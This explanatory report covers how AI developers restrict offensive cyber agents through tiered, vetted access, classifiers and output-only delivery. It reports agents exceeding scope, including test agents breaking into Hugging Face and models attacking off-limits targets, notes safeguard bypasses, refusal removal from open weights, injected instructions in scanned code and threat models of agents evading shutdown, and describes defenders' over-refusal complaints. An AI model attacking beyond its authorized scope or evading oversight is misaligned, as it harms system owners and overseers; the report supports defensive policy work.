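# Controlling who can obtain and use offensive AI agents: distribution limits, documentation and vetted access

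## What an offensive AI agent is and where it can be controlled

An offensive AI agent is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, joined to software that lets it carry out the steps of a computer attack by itself. It can also carry out a security test, because the steps are largely the same. Companies pay specialists to break into their networks so that weak points can be repaired before criminals find them, and most of these specialists now seem to use AI for this work. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of such work and found that 159 had used language-model tools for it in the previous year. The survey recruited through security communities, which may inflate the share. Developers and governments want specialists to have these agents and criminals not to, but they disagree about how to arrange that.

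A few terms recur throughout this report. A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do something the owner did not intend to allow. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so no fix exists yet. A penetration test is an attack on a system with its owner's permission. A capability is dual use when it serves both defence and attack, so the request alone does not show what the user intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". The person typing it may want to fix the code, or may have copied the code from a company they plan to attack.

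### One test, from permission to report

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested an agent called ARTEMIS on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines, and compared it with ten human professionals.

Before scanning began, the researchers and the university agreed which parts of the network could be tested, and the university's policy forbade destructive actions. A researcher watched the agent the whole time and could stop it, while the university's IT staff watched the network. The scanning then identified which machines responded and what software they ran. In this kind of test, the tester, human or machine, uses the scan results to pick services that look weak and checks whether the suspected flaws are real. If a flaw is real, the tester may exploit it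 to show how far an intruder could get. A successful exploit often reveals something new, such as a password or a previously hidden service, and the tester then repeats the process with more of the network visible.

ARTEMIS divided this labour between a supervising model and up to eight sub-agents at once. The supervising model kept a task list and gave each sub-agent a job with instructions written for it. When its working memory filled up, the system summarized its progress, cleared the memory and continued, which let it run for sixteen hours. A separate component checked that each finding was relevant and that the agent could reproduce it. The findings then went to the researchers, who worked with the IT staff to patch the flaws.

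In the first ten hours, the better of two ARTEMIS configurations submitted eleven findings, nine of them valid, and came second overall. It raised more false alarms than most of the humans and did poorly with programs that need a mouse and a screen. Its models date from 2025, and newer ones have since outperformed them.

Permission makes all this legal, and agents make it easier to overstep. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues gave 40 testers eight hours on identical networks and let half of them use an AI agent. The assisted testers averaged 15.3 findings, compared with 5.6 for those working alone. But 15 of the 20 assisted testers touched systems outside the agreed scope, compared with 2 of the 20 working alone. Four people accounted for most of the out-of-scope actions, but more assisted testers than unassisted ones still went out of scope when Yu and colleagues excluded those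 four and their matched counterparts. These were honest people doing what someone had asked them to do, so checking who the user is would not catch everything that can go wrong.

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which programs found, exploited and patched flaws without human help, but only in software built to the contest's specifications. Language models removed much of that restriction. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) reports that early agents built on GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of known flaws when given a description of each, but did poorly on zero-days. In September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, detected attackers using its model to break into several networks with little human direction.

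### The parts of an agent

An agent has several parts that different people distribute, and restricting one part may not restrict the others. The weights are the numbers that training produced, stored as files. If the developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model, which is then called an open-weight model. Hosted access means using a model that stays on somebody else's servers. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to plan and act. The tools are the scanners and other programs the agent calls, and the outputs are whatever it produces, including findings, exploits, reports and patches.

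| Part | Who distributes it | What can restrict it | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer; once public, anyone with a copy | Withholding, a gated download, a licence, law | Nobody can recall the copies, and holders can train refusals away |
| Hosted access | The developer, cloud companies, approved partners | User checks, filters, contracts, government orders | The host can tighten it or switch it off |
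| Harness code | AI companies, universities, individual programmers | Withholding, a licence, removal by the hosting site | Copies remain, and users can edit out built-in limits |
| Tools | Security firms and volunteers | Checks on buyers, licences, law; permissions set by whoever runs the agent | Public tools stay public; permissions bind only while the operator keeps them |
| Outputs | Whoever runs the agent | Filters, contracts, disclosure rules, law | Nobody can recall a published exploit, but a patch can make it useless |

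In a gated download, a website releases the weights only after the user proves who they are or accepts terms. This is somewhere between withholding the weights and publishing them, but probably closer to publishing, because the website checks each person once and anyone who gets through can pass the files on.

Hosted access is different because every request goes to the host. In 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after action by the US government (Malwarebytes, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban*). It later restored them with an extra filter. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic said the filter stopped a known method of bypassing its safeguards in over 99% of cases. Nobody could have disabled the models or added the filter if the weights had already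 been on thousands of private machines.

A host's customers may still pass their access to others. OpenAI forbids users approved for security work from reselling or proxying their access, but a separate programme lets chosen partners build its models into their own security products. These restrictions are contract terms, and enforcing them depends on OpenAI noticing a breach.

The harness and the model can come from different developers. OpenAI's security offering, *Daybreak*, packages the company's models with its own harness, Codex, and with security tools. But the testers in the experiment by Yu and colleagues used Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so the refusals Anthropic had trained into Claude did not apply.

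In 2025, withholding a good harness would have made a fair amount of difference. Lin and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5, in three harnesses on the university network. It beat five of the ten professionals in ARTEMIS, two in Codex, and none in an academic harness called CyAgent. On a set of small, self-contained hacking puzzles, it solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. ARTEMIS therefore improved the model's planning and ability to keep working on long tasks without adding to its security knowledge. Its developers published the code to give more defenders access to such tools. Special harnesses may be becoming less valuable, since Dotterrer and colleagues report that leading models can increasingly carry out attacks across many machines without one.

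Restricting the tools looks even less promising, because the attackers of September 2025 had their agent run open-source penetration-testing programs that were already public. An operator can usefully limit which tools an agent may call and where. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) advises customers to isolate agents from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to have an automatic reviewer approve risky actions before they run. These measures help an honest team whose agent goes out of scope, but an attacker who controls the harness can turn them off.

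Companies can restrict a model's outputs by contract as well as with filters. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an approved security firm may apply to use the models on a client's systems. The client then receives only finished work, such as a findings report or repaired code, and not the model's raw answers.

### Refusals, classifiers and model variants

People in the field often say that a model "refused" when any of several mechanisms may have stopped the request. It matters which one did, because a developer can lift only some of them for an individual customer.

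A refusal in the strict sense results from the developer training the model on harmful requests until it tends to decline them. This tendency is stored in the weights, so copying the weights copies it too. It affects a hospital's security team as much as a thief, and the developer cannot cleanly remove it for the hospital alone. Someone who has the weights can remove it with further training.

A safety classifier is an automated filter that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as risky. Anthropic makes its classifiers by prompting or specially training versions of Claude. Because a classifier is separate from the model, the developer can adjust it without retraining the model, or relax it for a particular account. The classifier runs on the developer's servers, so a person running downloaded weights has no classifier unless they install one.

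For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Prohibited uses include ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. High-risk dual use covers penetration testing and writing exploits. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign use includes secure coding and log analysis. Anthropic aims to block the first two categories entirely and also blocks much of the third as a "safety margin". It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which lets fewer attacks through but also stops more legitimate work. This affects people like the defenders in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), which reported that many were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

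Adjusting the margin does not solve this problem. Anthropic says that legitimate high-risk requests differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A filter that has only the text cannot verify either. Accordingly, under an earlier version of its rules, Anthropic blocked both prohibited and high-risk requests, but users could not apply through its verification programme to have the block on prohibited requests lifted.

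Turning off the filter leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so developers have begun to train specialized variants that refuse less. OpenAI has published figures that show the effect of the filters separately from the effect of training. It measured how often its models completed requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with the filters off for approved users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant of the same model trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialized security tasks, completed 95.0%.

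Removing the filter therefore did little for these requests. OpenAI wrote the test and filled it with requests from the far end of the range, so its results are weak evidence about everyday defensive work, where removing the filter may help much more. The variant beat the general model at turning known flaws into working exploits but scored lower on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes shorter reports. Much of what an approved customer gets is a model that will do the job when asked. A thief would get the same if the weights leaked, and would have few refusals left to train away.

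Developers can train other limits into a variant. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the November 2026 document that introduced a successor, describes the new model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Such training addresses the overstepping that Yu and colleagues observed, but a user with bad intentions could still set a harmful scope.

### What counts as high risk, and four ways to respond

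Policy researchers call the systems that would worry them most "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". They define such an agent as one that can plan and run complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. Besides breaking in, the agent must also be able to keep an operation going, which means setting up its own servers, finding money and computing power, coordinating copies of itself, avoiding detection and shutdown, and changing its methods when something fails.

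The threshold uses a scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that ranks attackers on five levels by their resources. A highly autonomous agent has to reach at least the third level, roughly what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million. Ransomware gangs work at that level, including the one that attacked Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel line, in 2021. ARTEMIS falls well short, having run for sixteen hours on a machine that the researchers supplied. The agents used in the September 2025 attacks came closer, doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets.

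A malicious user can still do a lot of damage with an agent well below this threshold. Above it, operators may also lose control of the agent, and checking their identities beforehand would not prevent that.

People disagree about how far to restrict such agents. Some would give a strong new model first to a chosen group of defenders, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, so that they can repair important software before attackers have anything comparable. Others would open access to anyone who can prove their identity and purpose, with stricter checks for more dangerous capabilities, which is roughly how the verification programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic work. A third group wants governments to decide who gets access, because the consequences reach well beyond any company's customers. Advocates of open publication would let everyone have the agents, because they think attackers will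 get them anyway and restrictions mostly shut out defenders with little money and few connections.

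## The case for releasing first to a chosen group of defenders

People who want selected defenders to get a strong new model first usually concede that attackers will eventually get a similar one. Other developers will train comparable models, and some of them will publish the weights or release the model with weak safeguards. The first developer can't prevent this, but for a while it can decide who has the capability.

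That time is valuable because repairing a flaw usually takes longer than exploiting it. An attacker who finds a flaw in a web browser needs one working exploit. The browser's maker has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, send it out and wait for people to install it, which often takes weeks or months. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) cites an estimate from the security firm Mandiant that the mean time to exploit is minus seven days, which means attackers are already often using a flaw before a patch for it exists. If both sides get a fast flaw-finding model on the same day, attackers can use the flaws they find that afternoon, before defenders have had time to repair them.

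Giving a small group of defenders a head start can protect many others because so many people run the same software. More than 1.4 billion devices run Windows, so when Microsoft fixes a flaw in it, the fix protects people who never had access to the model.

The argument for giving defenders a head start holds if a model can find serious flaws faster than their owners can repair them, even if it can't break everything. Most of the recent debate concerns one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that selling it to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers unknown exploits for essentially all the world's software. That is probably too strong, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that outside testers found it could not break out of a properly configured and patched sandbox, an isolated environment for running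 untrusted programs, by any new method.

The same reasoning counts against withholding a model from everyone, because software makers and hospitals would be unprepared if a foreign intelligence service built an equivalent or somebody stole the original. Policy researchers call this gap in preparation an "offensive overhang".

### Matching the release to the model and the user

The researchers call the general strategy "differential access", and their 2025 framework has three versions of it. "Promote access" suits weaker models. The developer opens the model to everyone and may also subsidize defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it. With "manage access", different users get different levels of access to the same model. A major software supplier might get it with almost no safeguards, while a small security firm could use it to write a demonstration exploit but not to plan a campaign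 against a named target. The public couldn't use the dual-use functions. "Deny by default" limits access to a few defenders, or in the extreme case to the developer and governments. The framework reserves it for models that would give poorly resourced hackers the abilities of a state, or that would find and exploit flaws too quickly for the usual process of reporting and patching to work.

To choose between these, the developer grades the model on a scale based on one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Level 0 means no security skill, level 3 matches a professional with three to ten years' experience, and level 6 matches a well-resourced state. The developer grades each skill separately and uses the highest grade, so a model with a 2 in one skill and a 5 in another counts as a 5. The grade is a stand-in for risk, which is much harder to measure because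 it also depends on what an attack costs and how quickly attackers take up new tools. Safeguards can lower the effective grade, so a developer can sell a filtered model to the public and give a few organizations the same model unfiltered.

The developer also grades the defenders. "Maturity" covers how secure an organization is and how well it could put the model to use, and "criticality" covers how much depends on it. The framework recommends three types of defender:

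- **Keystone defenders** score high on both. Examples are Apple, Microsoft, the big cloud companies and national cybersecurity agencies.
- **Low-maturity critical actors** matter just as much but lack the staff or the security. Many energy and water companies belong here.
- **Force multipliers**, such as independent security researchers, are less critical themselves but have the skill to find flaws that affect everyone else.

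The framework gives priority to keystone defenders and to critical organizations with immature security. A water company with two IT staff may need protection more than Apple does, but giving it access to a dangerous model is risky because an attacker could steal its login. The framework would therefore help such companies mostly through the security firms and equipment suppliers they already rely on.

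One of its worked examples is a "rapid response force" of keystone defenders. The developer brings together a small group of organizations, checks who they are and requires their staff to authenticate themselves when using the model. The members use the model to look for intruders in their systems and to find flaws in their software before releasing it, so that fewer products need patching after millions of people have installed them. Since the members may be competitors, they may need ways to cooperate without revealing trade secrets. The developer might remove unrelated dangerous skills from the model, such as those in biology, in case a member's employee turns out to be malicious. Governments could protect the group from antitrust claims, provided the protection was narrow enough not to give the incumbents an unfair advantage.

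### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did something close to this in 2026. On April 7 it announced a new general-purpose model, Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs without seeing the source, and run penetration tests.

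Scanning a large codebase with a frontier model is expensive, so Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations, whose software often depends on volunteers. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic had two main reasons for holding Mythos Preview back. The model could build exploits as well as find flaws, and nobody had filters good enough to prevent misuse of that ability. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that what concerned them most in internal testing was the model's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and combine these into a complete one. In a test described in the system card, Anthropic gave its models 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser,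 with several of its outer defences removed, and asked them to use a crash to run their own code. Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, could use only one, and unreliably. Outside testers also found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulated network had no active defences, so a well-run company would have been a harder target.

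The decision was voluntary. Anthropic's scaling policy ties safeguards to how dangerous its models become, but the company said the policy did not require it to withhold this one. Anthropic, or another developer with the same model, could have sold it.

Within the programme, Anthropic relied mainly on having picked the right members. The terms allowed only defensive security work, and Anthropic used classifiers to monitor for signs of misuse, including writing computer worms and exploits. It chose not to block anything the classifiers flagged, so that trusted defenders could work without interruption, and justified this by the small number of organizations with access.

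On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many came from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, industries that had few companies in the launch group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a rough criterion for choosing partners. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Before getting access, new members had to meet security requirements that the announcement did not list.

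It did not list the members either. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported, citing sources, that they included the security companies Netskope and Rubrik. Hale (2026), in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*, reported that BT was the first British company to join publicly. Oxide Computer Company (2026) announced later, in late July, that it was joining.

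It was hard to tell from outside how an organization got in. Anthropic picked the members, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes, and outside researchers had to use public models. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that selective access lets the AI companies earn money from models they consider too risky to sell openly. The safety argument may still be right, but the company deciding who needs the model gains from having them as customers. Anthropic itself suggested at the launch that an independent body might be best placed to run this kind of work in the medium term.

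A small closed group also makes the results hard to check. The advisory firm SingerLewak noted in *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026) that in late April outsiders could only partly test Anthropic's strongest claims, because many of the flaws were still secret, and that Anthropic had not named the vendor involved in a reported case of unauthorized access. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a broader programme of verified users would yield more reproducible results, because more kinds of organization would be reporting on more kinds of software. By June the Glasswing partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws, but that count doesn't show how much harder the software has become to attack.

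Anthropic never presented the arrangement as permanent. In a June announcement, it said it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and Glasswing had roughly 200 members. It also said that the safeguards for a general release did not yet exist. A week later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, behind its wide security filters. Glasswing members no longer had exclusive use of a Mythos-class model, but they still had one that would do high-risk security work.

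In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into Specialized Access, the most restricted tier of its verification programme. The tier's published conditions require organizations to have phishing-resistant logins, control over the devices their staff use, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. By default, no more than 25 people in an organization can use the tier, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. It warns that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization. This test is narrower than Glasswing's, which was based mainly on the importance of a partner's software.

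### Google's Fairwind Program

Google adopted a similar policy for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model it introduced in July 2026 with extra training in finding, confirming and patching flaws. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, argue that small models suit this work because an agent has to explore a huge number of paths through a program, and a cheap model can explore more of them for the same money. CodeMender, Google's harness for the model, can call it several times and combine the results in one report. On V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the model found 55 confirmed issues, compared with 47 for Google's general model and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6.

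Opus 4.6 was several months old by then. In another test, on code changes to its own browser, Chrome, Google left out newer rival models because their safeguards made them refuse the tasks. Many defenders complain about such refusals.

Although the model was trained for defense, it can also be used for attack. It found a memory flaw in one of Google's own services and wrote a reliable exploit that got past two standard protections. Google therefore offered it only to governments and trusted partners, and only through CodeMender.

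In September Google started the Fairwind Program with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. According to Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, priority goes to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose technology many others build on. The program had more than 650 partners at launch, over three times as many as Glasswing had in June. Google may have felt able to admit more partners because CodeMender gives them a ready-made process for finding and fixing flaws, so they don't need to build their own harness.

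Google DeepMind's published conditions for members of its *Fairwind Program* include phishing-resistant logins and records of which employees use the model. Only internal security teams may have access, and members may not share or resell that access. They may use the model to run authorized attack simulations, reverse-engineer software and analyse malware, but only for defence or academic research. Google also checks the security history and ethical record of organizations that apply.

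Google has published much less about how it chooses among applicants. When the first Flash Cyber model came out, TechRepublic found no selection criteria, no prices and no date for a general release. The Fairwind page mentions "our criteria" but doesn't list them. Applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, which probably favours existing customers. Anthropic's figure of 100 million people was vague, but a regional water company could at least use it to judge roughly whether it might qualify.

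Google's models also make it harder to say exactly what these programmes are withholding. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that the newer model scored 86.2% on CyberGym, which tests how well agents reproduce known flaws in real open-source software from a description. Anthropic had reported 83% for Mythos Preview in April. The two companies may have run the test differently, and CyberGym doesn't measure the ability to build full attack chains, which worried Anthropic most. Still, within five months a second company had a cheaper model that scored about as well at reproducing flaws.

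### Delivering the result without the model

Glasswing and Fairwind both let approved people instruct a model directly. A developer can reach many more defenders by sharing only the model's output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues for this approach. Most of the danger comes from users who can steer the model towards an attack. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less that they could misuse.

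Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, shows how this works. Suppose a company that makes hospital booking software has a business subscription:

1. An administrator at the company switches the product on, and an employee picks the code to scan.
2. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, reads the code and looks for vulnerabilities. The employee doesn't write its instructions.
3. The employee gets a list of findings. Each has a standard category for the type of flaw, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix.
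4. To make the repair, the employee opens Claude Code, which runs on whichever models the company could already use. The scan gives no access to Mythos 5 anywhere else.
5. A person has to review and approve every patch before it goes in.

The employee can never ask Mythos 5 to turn a finding into an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put the model inside products they already sell, on the same principle. A hospital could then benefit from Mythos 5 through its existing security software without applying to Anthropic or meeting the conditions for direct access. The differential-access framework recommends this route for critical organizations with weak security of their own.

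Google's CodeMender divides the work similarly. According to TechRepublic, the July preview used Google's public models. The model stayed on Google's servers and received selected pieces of code, while the customer's machines built the software and checked whether exploits worked.

Output-only delivery still leaves some risk. An attacker could take a precise description of an unpatched flaw to another model and have it write the exploit. Anthropic says that Claude Security is for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy a popular open-source program into a private folder and scan it. Customers who can't prompt the model still have some influence over it, because they supply the code it reads, and code can contain hidden instructions. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its task. The design mainly removes customers' freedom to use the strongest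 model to turn a flaw into a working attack.

For companies that want to serve customers of their own, Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements by who gets to direct the model.

| Arrangement | Who directs the model | What the customer gets | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The security firm's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
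| Constrained product | The product, within a fixed defensive task | The product's results, without the model's raw output | Open to applications for defensive work; Anthropic must be able to retain the data |
| Unconstrained product | Possibly the customer, for instance by typing prompts | Possibly the model's own answers | Not yet available |

A firm must join the verification programme and also get separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves customers without approval. The managed service relies most on human judgment, since a tester at the firm can use the model freely and has to decide what the client should see. A constrained product can serve far more customers because no employee needs to check each result, but its makers have to foresee how people might misuse it.

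Some security work doesn't fit into a fixed product. A penetration tester chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, as the ARTEMIS agent did on the university network. Someone investigating a break-in may need to ask about a strange file, then about the server it came from, then about an employee's account. Researchers who study new attack techniques can't specify the output in advance because they don't know what they'll find. Ordinary patching also sometimes calls for a working exploit, since a team with hundreds of reported flaws wants to know which ones an attacker could use.

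A client can still buy a penetration test as a managed service, but then the tester has direct access to the model and Anthropic has to vet the tester. For the most capable models, the differential-access framework has a more restrictive option, in which the model's owner carries out the attacks itself. Defenders would ask for a realistic simulation of a state attack and receive a report on their weak points. But they would have to let the owner into some of their most sensitive systems. If a government ran the service, they might worry that it would keep some flaws for its own use. If a company ran it, the price could be too high for the organizations that need it most.

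## The case for verifying users and opening access by tier

Many people who need to direct a strong model themselves would never be included on a list like Glasswing's. A freelance researcher, a hospital's security team and a small penetration-testing firm all do work that public models tend to block, but none of them maintains software that 100 million people rely on. Advocates of verified access would let all of them apply. The developer would check who they are and what they do, relax its safeguards accordingly, and monitor how they use the model.

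The argument for verifying users is that offensive AI agents are dual-use. A defender and a thief can type the same request, so the developer needs to know who is asking. OpenAI reasoned this way in February 2026 when it launched an "identity and trust-based framework", and acknowledged that earlier restrictions had caused friction for people working in good faith. It also expected many capable models, some open-weight, to be widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have strong ones first.

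Checking documents also scales better than picking partners. Nobody can personally know the hundreds of thousands of users Anthropic expects, but banks verify millions of customers, and AI developers can hire the same kind of identity-checking companies that banks use. In June, OpenAI argued that defenders everywhere needed "democratized access". The same month, Anthropic said it would expand its verification programme so that many more organizations could use Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks.

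A developer can also use what it knows about a user to tighten safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the general model it released in September, so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, the form that applicants fill in, that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse and that they work together with its other safeguards. The hope is that impostors will struggle to produce convincing papers, and that real professionals will avoid misuse because they could lose their reputation and livelihood. That seems reasonable, but a passport doesn't show whether the owner of a network agreed to a test. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules require users to submit proof of permission for each job, so the companies rely on users' promises that they have it.

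### From Trusted Access for Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

In February, OpenAI piloted Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its best model for security work. Researchers who needed something more permissive could express interest in an invite-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in usage credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

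In April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, its first model made specifically for security, to vetted professionals. By the middle of the year it had three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with safeguards that interfered less with defensive work. A smaller group could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive variant for penetration testing and similar jobs, if they accepted stronger verification and closer control of their accounts. According to CyberMaterial, OpenAI gave an updated version to only about 30 partners in June.

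On August 10 OpenAI reorganized the scheme, by then part of Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds the specialized Cyber models and covers offensive-style work, including penetration tests. Axios noted that the change came days after OpenAI delayed Astra because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

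GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's risk framework and one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber. Only a select group of Red customers got it at first. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, attributes this limit to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

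OpenAI was also worried that the agent itself might attack systems it wasn't supposed to, which vetting users can't prevent. In July, agents in the company's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while working on a task from OpenAI. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI built a test that gives the model a difficult target surrounded by easier ones that are off limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked an off-limits target in 5.51% of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. When GPT-6 Cyber also had written safety instructions, it never did. OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the rate in real use may be higher.

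OpenAI has widened access to each model over time. When it released GPT-6 Cyber, it began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber, then about three months old, to every Red customer, and promised to do the same with the new model over the following weeks. At the end of November it still required separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. In practice, OpenAI combines tiers with early access for a selected few, similar to Glasswing's approach but on a shorter timetable.

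Blue relaxes refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but a customer who has only Blue gets standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and on the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals. It now takes applications for Red only from organizations, though a few individuals have access as an exception. A freelance researcher therefore has to choose between the newest model with standard safeguards and an older one with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI says it is working to extend relaxed refusals on Astra to Blue. Until it does, "democratized access" describes the aim more accurately than the result.

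### The controls around an approved account

Only the identity check and the monitoring do much against a dishonest customer. The other controls mostly guard against someone else using an honest customer's access, which is a real danger when an account can reach a model that will write exploits.

Individuals prove their identity first. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check, a bank-style "know your customer" check, and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI uses the identity company Persona for this. An organization applies through its administrator, and OpenAI may ask about its security team, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain which check failed, and the company has had to withdraw Blue access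 from some individuals because of a fault in its process.

The check ties an account to a person, but a thief who later steals the password would get the same access. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that holds a secret nobody can copy off it. A fake login page that captures typed passwords can't capture this secret. OpenAI first set the deadline for September 1 and later gave existing members until October 1.

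The key must have current certification under FIDO2, an industry standard for secure logins, and must prove what model it is when the user registers it. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager, because those can move between devices. Members left without a qualifying key can lose their approval and then have to verify their identity again. Organizations in Red must instead use single sign-on, where staff log in to everything through one company account, and enforce a second login step.

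After an organization is approved, an owner of its account must still switch Daybreak on for a particular project, which can't be the default project that every account starts with. In Codex, the owner switches it on for particular staff roles. Suppose a retailer uses OpenAI's models for both its security team and its website chatbot. If the relaxed safeguards covered the whole account, any visitor to the website could type an attack request into the chatbot and perhaps get an answer.

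Users then have to ask for the relaxed safeguards each time. In Codex they use a toggle, which is off by default. Software that calls the model directly has to include a field naming Blue or Red in each request. Naming Red in this field doesn't grant access to it, and the user still has to specify the model separately. These steps let an approved developer do ordinary coding under the usual limits and reserve the relaxed model for security tests.

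OpenAI also requires GPT-6 Cyber customers to register the internet addresses that their requests will come from, and it rejects requests from elsewhere. Someone who steals a customer's API key, the secret string that a program uses to log in, can't use it from an unregistered address, but could still use it after breaking into the customer's network.

OpenAI also keeps some of its filters running after approval. They can block a request, slow it down or send it to another model, and the model can still refuse. Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no record of a customer's requests, but customers who already have it don't automatically lose it. Those customers must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

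The ban on resale matters because, without it, an approved company could offer the model through its own website to thousands of people OpenAI had never checked. The partner programme for security firms includes IBM, CrowdStrike and the testing firms NCC Group and SpecterOps. OpenAI requires the access to stay with the partner, and says safeguards can include identity checks, logging and an agreed scope for each test.

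### What the completion-rate test measures

Getting through these checks makes a large difference to what a user can obtain. OpenAI's test of advanced offensive requests, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, also covered the older GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the full August results were:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
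| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The third row helps explain why OpenAI trained a new variant. Even its most permissive model had been refusing more than two in five of these requests from approved specialists, and researchers had complained. The step from Blue to Red is the one that matters for penetration testers.

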